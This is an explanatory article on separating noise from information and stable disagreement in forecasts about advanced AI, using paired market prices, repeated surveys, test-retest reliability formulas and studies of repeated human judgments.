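# Measuring noise in forecasts about AI by comparing duplicate forecasts

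## What duplicate forecasts are and why AI forecasts need them

A duplicate forecast is a second forecast of a question that someone has already forecast. Researchers collect duplicates to find out how much of a judgment is random. If the same question gets two different answers under the same conditions, at least one of them reflects something other than the question. Duplicates are useful for studying predictions about advanced artificial intelligence because most of these predictions concern events that are years or decades away or too vaguely defined to check. Researchers can't yet measure the accuracy of such predictions, but they can measure how well a second attempt agrees with the first.

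The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* reported the odds that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would announce during the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system as smart as a person. The odds ranged from 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest sites where people bet money on questions like this. The higher figure is more than a third larger than the lower. Traders on one site may have known something that traders on the other did not, or the two groups may have disagreed about how eager OpenAI would be to make the announcement. The sites may also have had slightly different rules for settling the bet. Or the gap may have been noise, caused by a few trades that happened to be made on one site that day.

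### Forecasts, markets and surveys

A forecast about AI usually gives either the probability of an event by a given date or the date by which the event has a given probability. A careful forecaster gives several pairs of dates and probabilities, which together make up a probability distribution over years. The width of that distribution shows how uncertain the forecaster is, which is easy to mistake for noise. A researcher who puts a 10% chance on some machine arriving by 2032 and a 90% chance on its arriving by 2110 is very uncertain, but their forecast is not noisy if they would give exactly the same figures next week.

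In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and they read the price as a probability. In one snapshot of Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a share that pays a dollar if the AI company Anthropic goes public at a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents, and a share that pays a dollar otherwise cost 37.3 cents. The two prices add up to more than a dollar, so they only place the probability between 62.7% and 68.3%, and the displayed 65.5% is the midpoint. That range is wider than the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket in the OpenAI case, although this was a fairly small market, with about $68,000 traded on that bracket. Some markets use play money, such as Manifold, where The Information found traders evenly split on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2036.

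On a community forecasting platform, members enter their own probabilities instead of trading contracts. Metaculus, the best-known one, combines these probabilities into a single figure called the Community Prediction. Members gain a track record instead of money.

In an expert survey, researchers put a set of questions to a defined group of people and combine their answers. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also used HLMI for a less demanding definition, human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than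 the median person paid to do them. A consistent person could give quite different years for the two definitions.

"Transformative AI" is looser still. Some writers use it for AI that would affect a whole civilization, for example by being powerful enough to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or to double the pace of technological progress. Others tie the term to a number, such as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of the highest output of any earlier year. Somebody who expects HLMI in 2045 might expect that growth ten years later, or never. A gap between one person's date for HLMI and another's date for transformative AI can therefore reflect the difference in definitions as much as any disagreement between them.

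### Why two forecasts of one question differ

Forecasts can differ even when the question wording is identical. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää uses a game to separate the possible reasons. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and the forecaster states the probability that both flips came up heads. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%.

Suppose three forecasters estimate, over many rounds, the chance that two flips of a fair coin both land heads. The first forecaster sees the first flip and answers 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her answers vary with the outcome, as they should, and this variation is information. The second sees a flip of an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the real one, and answers in the same way. His answers also average 25% and vary just as much, but their variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome. The third sees nothing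 and wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he answers 36% in every round. His answers are too high each time, which is bias, or error in the same direction across forecasts.

Anyone studying AI forecasts faces the problem that the answers of the first two people don't show which of them was watching the right coin. Finding out requires either the outcomes or a comparison of forecasts based on the same information, so that information cannot be the reason they differ. Such a comparison does not reveal bias, because two people who both believe in the 60% coin will both answer 36%, and the difference between them is zero. Two people watching the same irrelevant coin will also give the same answer. Comparing their answers therefore hides the random error they have in common, which is called shared noise.

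Both information and bias turn up in real AI forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Their main reason was that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete had been growing faster than they had thought. (The group shortened its forecasts again in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026.) A change that comes with new data is mostly information, though people can also find good reasons for a drift that would have happened anyway. The clearest case of bias comes from Todd (2026), who scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly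 everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, missed by the most, and two of them could have agreed exactly while both being badly wrong.

Forecasters can also differ for a fourth reason, which is that they disagree about which evidence matters. Satopää's game leaves this out because everyone in it can find out which coin matters, but people often disagree about what matters for AI. Two researchers can read the same benchmark results, and one will take them as strong evidence that HLMI is close while the other thinks they have little to do with it. If the two still differ in the same direction when someone asks them again, they have a stable disagreement. In practice, stable disagreement is mixed with the other reasons forecasts differ. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes 33 superforecasters whose median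 in 2022 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters who had engaged much more with AI, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. Some of that difference comes from information, since ChatGPT came out in between and Samotsvety had predicted later dates the year before. We can't tell from the two figures alone how much of the rest is stable disagreement and how much would vanish if the same people answered again on another day.

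The vocabulary for random error comes largely from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about doctors, judges and inspectors who reach different verdicts on identical cases. Its definition of noise is broader than forecasters need. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein give the example of two judges sentencing the same ten defendants, and identify three sources of variation between the judges.

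Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges, some of whom are tough and others lenient. Similarly, one AI researcher might give earlier dates than her colleagues for every milestone on a questionnaire. Pattern noise is a difference in how people rank the cases. A generally tough judge may go easy on certain offenses. Likewise, compared with his colleagues, a researcher might expect AI to write a bestselling novel sooner but to assemble any LEGO set later, perhaps because he works on language and is skeptical of robotics. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's answers to the same question at different times, because of tiredness, mood or hurry. For example, a researcher might answer 2045 for HLMI on a Monday and 2060 the following week, without having learned anything in between.

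Level, pattern and occasion noise are all faults in court sentencing, because a sentence should not depend on who hands it down. In forecasting, lasting differences in level and pattern are better counted as stable disagreement, because a researcher who gives early dates may have a theory behind them, and the theory may be right. That leaves the word "noise" for variation that reflects no difference in information or settled opinion. This includes occasion noise and chance effects in group forecasts, such as which researchers happened to open the survey email or which traders happened to be awake.

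### Why scoring is little help

The usual way to test forecasters is to wait for the outcomes and score their forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Given enough questions, scoring can also separate noise from information. Satopää did this with data on hundreds of questions and thousands of forecasters from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question, whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by the end of 2011, was settled within four months.

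Questions about advanced AI are rarely like that. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some of their respondents for the probability of human-level machine intelligence within 50 years, and nobody can score those answers before 2069. Other forecasts have no closing date at all. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about whether anyone will be able to score the prediction "AGI 2027", discusses the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich that includes grades for its predictions from the year before. Of the report's nine new predictions, "AGI 2027" is the only one without a definition. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, which uses the definition of AI that beats the top 10% of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date for that is 2050, so even a forecast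 with a precise definition may not be scorable for a couple of decades.

A single question may settle very little about which forecast was better, even if it closes on time. If OpenAI makes no AGI announcement in the year of the bet, the 11% forecast scores 0.012 and the 15% forecast scores 0.023, so the 11% forecast wins. If OpenAI does make the announcement, the 15% forecast wins. Neither result is much evidence of which forecast was more sensible beforehand. Finding that out takes many comparable questions, but HLMI will arrive at most once, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

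Skill on short-term questions may partly indicate skill on long-term ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting programs now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but it treats how far that success declines on other kinds of questions as an open problem.

Comparing duplicate forecasts doesn't require waiting for the outcome. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander asked two companies' forecasting programs how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%. He wrote that ideally one would wait until 2040, but for the time being he compared the answers with each other. Such close agreement is evidence that neither figure is a random draw. It is much weaker evidence that either is correct, since forecasting programs usually run on similar language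 models and may well read the same web pages. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centers, the programs answered 1% and 2.2%. He believed neither answer, because the question was unlike anything the programs had a record on.

### Three kinds of duplicate

The evidence about AI forecasts comes from pairs of markets, repeated surveys and people who answered the same question twice. In each case, it matters how closely the duplicate matches the original. An exact duplicate has the same wording and the same rule for deciding the outcome. A near-duplicate differs slightly in wording, definition or deadline, so some of the gap between the two forecasts may be a sensible response to that difference rather than noise.

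Prices from two prediction markets are duplicate forecasts only if the markets settle their contracts by the same rule. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, published by the crypto wallet Solflare, reprints Kalshi's rule, under which the contract pays if OpenAI itself announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. A contract settled by a panel of outside experts would be a near-duplicate at best, because experts may dispute a company's announcement. Even when the rules match, the two prices are not independent, because traders can see both and can buy on the site with the lower price and sell on the other, which pulls the prices together. Comparing two markets can show how much prices for the same claim differ, but not the errors that both crowds share.

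Researchers can repeat a survey in two ways, and some studies combine them. One is to put the same question to a new sample from the same population. Zhang and colleagues largely did this when they followed up a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, though they changed the definition for the new sample. The other is to divide one sample at random and word the question differently for each part, for instance by asking some people for the probability of an event by a given year and others for the year that matches a given probability. A systematic change in answers caused by wording alone is called a framing effect. Comparing samples or wordings can show how much a group's answer depends on who replied and how the question was worded, but not whether any single respondent would answer the same way twice.

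Measuring how steady a person's judgment is over a given interval requires asking the same person twice. Psychologists use the term test-retest reliability for the share of the variance between people's answers that is stable when they are asked again. A survey that goes back to the same respondents is called a panel, and Zhang and colleagues ran a small one alongside their new sample by recontacting people who had answered the 2016 questions. It is hard to choose how long to wait before asking again. After an hour, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are. After three years, roughly the interval in that panel, they have seen a good deal of AI progress and may have good reason to change their answer. The two answers alone cannot show whether a change came from noise or from new information.

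## Calculating noise from pairs of forecasts

Suppose a researcher has asked 50 experts the same question twice. Some experts' two answers match, and others' are far apart. Medical measurements can vary in a similar way. *Statistics Notes* (1996), part of a series in the medical journal BMJ, gives four measurements of lung function for each of 20 schoolchildren. One child's readings differ because the child varies, because the measuring varies, or both. Statisticians have a standard way to turn such readings into a single figure for random error. The method also works for forecasts, but news about AI can change an expert's forecast between the two answers, so some of the difference may not be random error.

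### The parts of an answer

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write every measurement as the sum of three parts. For a forecast, the sum looks like this:

answer = question's average + person's stable deviation + noise

The question's average is the mean answer the whole population of forecasters would give. A person's stable deviation is her settled opinion minus that average, so it is positive for someone who always thinks the event more likely than her colleagues do. Noise is her answer on a given occasion minus her settled opinion. The model assumes that noise averages to zero over many occasions, and that the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in another or to the person's settled opinion. Bias that everyone shares is part of the question's average, so the model has no separate term for it.

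Stable deviations and noise vary independently, so the total variance between people's forecasts is the sum of the variances of the two. (The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) A single survey gives only this total, so it can't show how much of it is noise. If ten experts give dates for HLMI ranging from 2030 to 2100, each might hold a firm theory, or they might all be guessing.

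The model also assumes that noise is equally large wherever a person's opinion lies. This is wrong on the percentage scale, because someone who believes 50% may well say 45% next time, but someone who believes 1% will not say −4%. Forecasting researchers therefore often convert probabilities to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2 and 1% becomes −4.6. In percentage points, Alexander's two forecasting programs differed more about colds (7% and 8.8%) than about the treaty (1% and 2.2%). In log-odds, they differed by 0.25 about colds and 0.80 about the treaty. This fits common sense better, since one program gave the treaty more than twice the probability that the other did.

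Forecasts of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. A researcher has to replace a 0% answer with something like 0.1% or 0.01%, and the choice between those two changes the log-odds by 2.3, a larger shift than most real changes of mind produce.

For questions that ask for a date, the equivalent is log-years, the logarithm of the number of years until the event. A researcher who says 2045 in late 2026 and 2060 a week later has gone from 19 years to 34, a change of 0.58. Going from 2100 to 2115 is a change of only 0.18. Both counts must start from the same date. Otherwise, someone who says 2036 in both 2026 and 2029 would seem to have gone from 10 years to 7, a change of 0.36, without having changed their mind. For someone who says 2076 both times, the false change would be 0.06.

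### Half the mean squared difference

Subtracting each person's first answer from their second cancels the question's average and the person's stable deviation, because both answers contain them. This leaves the second answer's noise minus the first answer's noise. The variance of the difference between two unrelated quantities is the sum of their variances, so the variance of these changes is twice the noise variance. Halving it gives the noise variance. Bland derives the same factor of two for medical measurements in *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?*

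One refinement is necessary, because a whole group may move together. If a striking AI product comes out between the two surveys, everyone may raise their probabilities somewhat, and that common shift is not noise. The researcher works out the average change and subtracts it from each person's change:

noise variance = ½ × mean of (change − average change)²

Suppose four researchers change their forecasts from 5% to 10%, from 20% to 12%, from 30% to 60% and from 50% to 60%. In log-odds, the changes are about +0.7, −0.6, +1.3 and +0.4, with an average of +0.45. Subtracting the average leaves +0.25, −1.05, +0.85 and −0.05, and the squares of these add up to 1.89. Dividing by three, rather than four, because the average was calculated from the same numbers, gives 0.63, and half of that is about 0.32. The standard deviation of the noise is the square root of this, about 0.56 log-odds.

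A group's forecasts can shift even without news. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, studied people's probability judgments over repeated sessions and found that the center of the answers was about 2.5 times as likely to shift as their variability. The shifts had no preferred direction. Variability also tended to fall over the early sessions, so noise may be larger the first time someone answers a question than the second. In that case, the formula gives the average of the two noise variances. It also averages over people if some are steadier than others, which *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of lecture notes, treats as acceptable for the sake of a simple model.

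In an invented example with a larger group, the experts' answers on one occasion have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, so their variance is 2.25. When the researcher asks them again, the changes in their answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 after subtracting the common shift. The variance of the changes is also 1.0, and the noise variance is half that, 0.5, or about 22% of 2.25. The remaining variance of 1.75 is stable disagreement.

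That share is smaller than most people would guess from comparing 1.0 with 1.5, because each change contains the noise of two answers. Removing all the noise would narrow the standard deviation between experts only from 1.5 to 1.32. But the noise in any one person's answer has a standard deviation of 0.71 log-odds, enough to double or halve the odds. An expert whose settled view is 10% would give an answer between 5% and 18% about two times in three. By Bland's rule, about one expert in twenty would change their answer by more than 1.96 log-odds, the distance from 10% to 44%, without having learned anything.

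Reliability is one minus the share of noise, which gives 0.78 here. It also equals the correlation between people's first and second answers if the amount of noise is the same on both occasions, because the stable deviation is the only difference between people that both answers share. According to Liljequist and colleagues, people often take values above 0.8 or 0.9 as a sign of good or excellent reliability, but the standard should depend on what the measurement is for. Below 0.5, the answers vary more because of noise than because of stable differences between people.

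Reliability depends on how much the forecasters differ from one another as well as on how noisy they are. If a researcher recruits experts who mostly agree, so that the variance of their stable deviations is only 0.5, the same noise variance of 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.5, even though these experts are as steady as the others. Noise variance is therefore a safer figure for comparing two studies of AI forecasts.

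Researchers should also report the common shift separately. If the whole group in the example had moved up by 1.0 log-odds and the researcher had forgotten to subtract this, the mean squared change would have been 2.0 and the estimated noise variance 1.0, double the right figure. Liljequist and colleagues distinguish reliability for consistency, which leaves out the common shift, from reliability for absolute agreement, which counts it as error. In this example, the two would be 0.78 and 0.64. They recommend reporting both when there is a shift, since it matters for some purposes. For example, if everyone in a group adds ten years to their forecast date, the group has been consistent, but at least one of its two medians must be wrong, which matters to a government planning around them.

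### What makes the estimate too low

The formula requires the noise in the two answers to be uncorrelated. If some of the noise in the first answer carries over to the second, that part cancels in the subtraction, just as the forecaster's stable opinion does. The estimate then equals the true noise variance multiplied by one minus the correlation between the noise in the two answers.

In surveys the obvious cause is memory, since a respondent who repeats a remembered guess shows no change. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, warns that memory may make reliability look too high when the retest comes within a few days, and that a gap of several months may make it look too low.

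Shared noise has the same effect on a pair of prediction markets. The two sites' odds of an AGI announcement by OpenAI, 11% and 15%, differ by 0.36 log-odds. Half the square of that is 0.063, which gives a noise standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors on the two sites had a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the noise variance would show up in the gap. The true standard deviation would then be about 0.56. Nobody can observe the correlation directly. A gap between two markets with identical rules therefore indicates roughly how much noise there is at least, and a small gap is poor evidence that there is little. (A single gap is very imprecise evidence in any case.)

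### What makes the estimate too high

News between the two occasions can make the noise estimate too high. News that moves everyone equally has no effect on the estimate, because the common shift is removed, but people seldom react equally. One expert sees a new model write good software and brings her date forward by ten years, while another leaves his unchanged. The variance of these personal reactions adds to the variance of the changes, and half of it ends up in the noise estimate. Suppose that 0.4 of the variance of 1.0 in the worked example came from different reactions to news. The true noise variance would be 0.3 rather than 0.5, its share of the total variance would be 13% rather than 22%, and the reliability would be 0.87.

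Small differences in wording have a similar effect. If the first question asks about machines that can do 90% of tasks and the second asks about machines that can do all of them, most experts will give a later date the second time. Subtracting the average shift removes the average delay, but the noise estimate still includes the experts' real disagreement about how long the last 10% of tasks will take. With a single pair of markets, a researcher can't subtract an average shift because there is only one change. That requires many pairs of questions that differ in the same way.

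Wording can also change the amount of noise. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* covers household surveys in seven countries that question the same people year after year. Questions about a person's current health and questions about their health in general had different reliabilities. Vague questions about AI might well produce noisier answers than precise ones, in which case a noise estimate from one wording would not apply to another.

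These distortions can offset each other. In a retest after two months, forecasters might remember some of their first answers and have learned some news since, so the noise estimate could be plausible but accurate only by chance.

### Adding a third answer

Noise doesn't build up over time, so a hurried answer adds the same error whether it is compared with an answer given soon afterwards or four years later. But opinions that respond to news tend to drift further from where they started. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise used this difference to separate noise from the effect of news, with three rounds of questions to the same people.

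Call the correlation between the first and second answers r12, between the second and third r23, and between the first and third r13. Noise weakens all three correlations by the same factor, the reliability. Real change weakens r12 by the stability of people's opinions between rounds one and two, and r23 by their stability between rounds two and three. It weakens r13 by both stabilities, one after the other. Multiplying r12 by r23 gives the reliability twice and each stability once. Dividing by r13, which contains the reliability once and each stability once, leaves the reliability:

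reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

If r12 and r23 are both 0.6 and r13 is 0.48, the reliability is 0.36/0.48, or 0.75. Someone with only the first two rounds would estimate it at 0.6 and attribute 40% of the variance to noise instead of 25%. If opinions never changed, r13 would also be 0.6, and the formula would give 0.6. If people answered without any noise and only their opinions changed, r13 would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the formula would give 1.

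Valera has a case where the correction matters a great deal. A group of 74 adults took a test on family planning before a three-day training course, right after it and six months later. The correlation between the first two tests was only 0.59, which looks like a poor test. Heise's formula gave a reliability of 0.98. On that reading the scores changed because the course taught some people more than others, much as a year of AI news might teach some forecasters more than others. (A figure of 0.98 for a short multiple-choice test is hard to believe, and the small sample may have flattered it.)

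The formula assumes that the noise in each round is unrelated to the noise in the other rounds and to people's opinions. It also assumes that a person's opinion in the first round can affect their opinion in the third only through their opinion in the second. If reliability is not the same in all three rounds, the result applies only to the second.

Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the formula to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for factual questions and 0.66 for questions about attitudes. Over the three interviews, the share of people with hardly any confidence in banks rose from 15% to 23% to 42%. This didn't distort the reliability estimate, because a shift shared by everyone doesn't affect correlations,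 and people's order from most to least confident held up fairly well.

The question about confidence in the people running the executive branch had an estimated reliability of 10.0, although reliability cannot exceed 1. The 2008 election had put a different party in charge, so answers from 2010 were almost uncorrelated with answers from 2006, and the calculation divides by that correlation. Five other questions had estimates near 1.1, which Hout and Hastings attributed to chance. They also suspected that the recession broke the rule about the first round. Somebody who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than somebody who had been out of work all along.

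AI forecasters could break the rule in the same way. A researcher might expect HLMI in 2060, say 2035 in the excitement after a product launch, and later return to 2060, so that her third answer depends on her first. People like her raise r13, which makes the formula underestimate reliability and count their temporary change of opinion as noise.

*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that the estimate can vary a great deal from sample to sample even when the assumptions hold, especially when opinions are changing fast. Minor violations of the assumed process of change can also bias it badly. With 49 people, the number in Zhang and colleagues' panel of AI researchers, an r13 of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.11. If the other two correlations stay at 0.6, moving r13 up or down by that much gives a reliability anywhere from 0.61 to 0.97. The formula can't be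 applied to their panel anyway, because it has only two rounds.

### Testing how far a forecast moves

Another method is available when someone has revised a probability many times. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p. Uncertainty is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero for someone who is sure. The paper proves that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty, so if she keeps changing her mind, she should on average be getting surer.

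For a single revision from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p−1)(p−q). A rational forecaster can't expect her next probability to be higher or lower than her current one, because if she did, she would already have changed it. The expected value of p−q is therefore zero, and so is that of the whole expression.

The two coins from Satopää's game make a good check. A forecaster starts at 25% for two heads, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, she goes to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals her starting uncertainty.

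By contrast, someone who gives 10%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10% for some AI milestone in successive months has a movement of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, but is as uncertain at the end as at the start. That looks like noise, but it might also come from alternating good and bad news. The coin watcher who sees heads first also moves more than she expected to, without making a mistake. A single series of forecasts can't show that the forecaster is noisy unless it moves a great deal. For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the outcome is known, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster's movement exceeds 5 no more than 5% of the time, and with a tighter argument they lower the limit to 2.69. Their simulations suggest that the real limit is nearer 1.31, but almost no AI forecast will move even that much, since a jump from 10% to 90% adds only 0.64.

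The test becomes useful over many paths. If a forecaster's reports contain independent noise, her movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by an average of twice the noise variance per revision. Half the average excess per revision therefore estimates the noise variance, as in the pair formula, but in probabilities rather than log-odds. Noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points adds an average of 0.005 per revision. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% expects a total movement of 0.09 until the question is settled, and noise alone would add that much over 18 revisions.

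Unlike a Brier score, the test works on unresolved questions. But noise is only one possible cause of excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters in the IARPA tournament and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Random misreporting could explain this only if someone who believed 50% gave answers spread over nearly 50 percentage points, which they considered far too much. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. Systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence, are a likelier explanation for much of the excess.

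*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This mistake may matter especially for AI, because forecasters who follow AI get a steady supply of weak evidence, such as benchmark scores, product demonstrations and interviews. If they all overreact to the same demonstration, their forecasts will all move too far in the same direction, which is closer to bias than to noise.

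Forecasters can also pass the test without forecasting well. Someone who never revises passes because their forecasts show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. Satopää's forecaster who watches the wrong coin also passes, unless we add the real outcome to the end of his series. The test applies to probabilities, not to dates on their own. A forecaster's expected year for HLMI can move by any amount without showing that she is irrational, unless she also states how uncertain she is about it. In that case, her expected squared movement should equal the expected fall in the variance of her distribution.

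Augenblick and Rabin found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair, but only after they removed very rapid price changes that looked like side effects of trading. A market's price may thus be noisy from minute to minute even if it is not noisy from day to day.

### How many pairs a study needs

An estimate of noise from few pairs has a large error. Bland's *What is the standard error of the within-subject standard deviation, sw?* uses the fact that a variance calculated from normally distributed data follows a chi-squared distribution. The relative standard error of a noise variance from n pairs is therefore about √(2/n), or about 20% for 49 pairs. In the worked example, the noise variance would be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.78. If the total variance of 2.25 were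 known exactly, the interval for the share of noise would run from about 15% to 35%. One pair of market prices gives a relative standard error of 141%, so it is very weak evidence of how noisy the two markets usually are.

Precision improves slowly as pairs are added. Getting from 20% to 10% takes about 200 pairs, and there may not be 200 leading AI researchers willing to fill in the same questionnaire twice. *How can I decide the sample size for a repeatability study?* explains that precision depends on both the number of people and the number of answers per person. Asking 49 people three times gives about as much information on noise as asking 98 people twice, and the third round also makes it possible to use Heise's formula.

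Real answers are often not bell-shaped, which makes the problem worse. Suppose one of the 49 experts misreads the question and goes from 1% to 99%, a change of 9.2 in log-odds. Because the calculation squares each change, this one expert would add almost 0.9 to a noise variance that was 0.5 without the mistake.

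## How noisy people's probability judgments are

Psychologists have long asked people to make the same judgment twice, and their results give a benchmark for AI forecasts. If people's answers about ordinary matters change by some amount when nothing relevant has happened, a change of that size in someone's AI forecast is little evidence that they have learned anything.

### Asking for the same judgment again

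*An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993) had people repeatedly express probabilities as numbers, odds and pie diagrams. This design let the researchers tell random changes from systematic ones, such as the effects of practice. People gave reliable answers in all three formats, by every measure of reliability used. Their probabilities also fell slightly during the experiment, which the researchers linked to people becoming less overconfident. A shift shared across people isn't noise, but it means a person's first set of probabilities may not be typical of their later ones.

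Curley and Golden, whose retests showed shifts in no particular direction, argued against the common method of looking for systematic changes by fitting a regression line that predicts the second answers from the first. They preferred to test directly whether the center and spread of the answers had moved. One problem with the regression line is that noise alone flattens its slope. With the reliability of 0.78 from the earlier worked example, experts whose first answers were 1.0 log-odds above the mean would give second answers averaging only 0.78 above it, because chance probably helped to make their first answers so high. An analyst might conclude that experts with extreme views about AI had moderated them, when nobody's settled opinion had changed.

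Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, in tasks that resembled their everyday work. The studies covered medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. Some repeated the cases within a single session, and others did so days or months later. Average reliability differed between the fields and between the two kinds of repeat, but the studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Weather forecasting is the closest of these fields to predicting AI, but meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained, which probably helps them develop steadier habits than AI forecasters can.

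When economists tested and retested students' expectations about earnings, reliability was about 0.59 in 2015 and 0.67 in 2016, measured on the logarithm of earnings. So about a third to two fifths of the variance in a single round of answers was noise, on a subject that most students have presumably thought about. Reliability would be lower still in a sample of more similar students.

Studies of forecasting talent usually measure a different kind of consistency, which is whether people who are accurate on some questions are also accurate on others. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two forecasting formats on 36 questions, using data from 1,147 people who completed five surveys. In one format, people gave probabilities for five possible ranges for the answer. In the other, they gave the values they thought had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of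 being too high. Accuracy was considerably more consistent across questions in the second format, so the researchers needed fewer questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones. But people also made more errors in that format and showed more signs of not understanding it.

This matters for AI because surveys about HLMI use both formats. Consistent accuracy is not evidence of steady answers, because a forecaster's score is an average over many questions and much of the noise in the individual answers cancels out. The same person might rank near the top every year and still give quite different answers to the same question on Monday and Thursday.

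### What a second guess is worth

Another line of research estimates noise from how much averaging improves accuracy. If someone guesses the same quantity twice, averaging the two guesses reduces the noise but not the person's stable error.

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), after publishing their plan. In both experiments, the average of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess.

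The published errors also make it possible to work out the noise itself. For any two guesses, the average of their squared errors exceeds the squared error of their average by a quarter of the squared difference between them. Noise variance is half the mean squared difference, so it is twice that excess:

noise variance = 2 × (average error of the two guesses − error of their average)

In the first group of the Leuven experiment, the mean squared errors were 589 for the first guess, 615 for the second and 541 for the average of the two. The first two figures average 602, which exceeds 541 by 61. The noise variance is therefore 122, and its square root is a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The same calculation for all four groups gives these results:

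| Experiment and delay | People | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, no delay | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 13 points |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 16 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, no delay | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 11 points |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 13 points |

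These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers asked for a *different* second guess, so someone who would have repeated 30% had to give another number. The calculation also doesn't subtract any common shift between the first and second guesses. But the noise is larger after three weeks in both experiments, which suggests that people who answered again immediately may have remembered their first guess and stayed close to it. Waiting did not consistently make averaging the two guesses more useful. In the original experiment, the delay significantly increased the average's gain over the first guess but not over the second, and Steegen and colleagues found the reverse.

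Asking someone to guess again without special instructions can produce much less noise. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had students in Basel date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. One group dated the events again, and averaging each student's two guesses reduced the error by only 0.3%. Another group had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then guess again. Averaging reduced this group's error by 4.1%. Averaging a student's first guess with that of another, randomly chosen student reduced the error by 7.1%.

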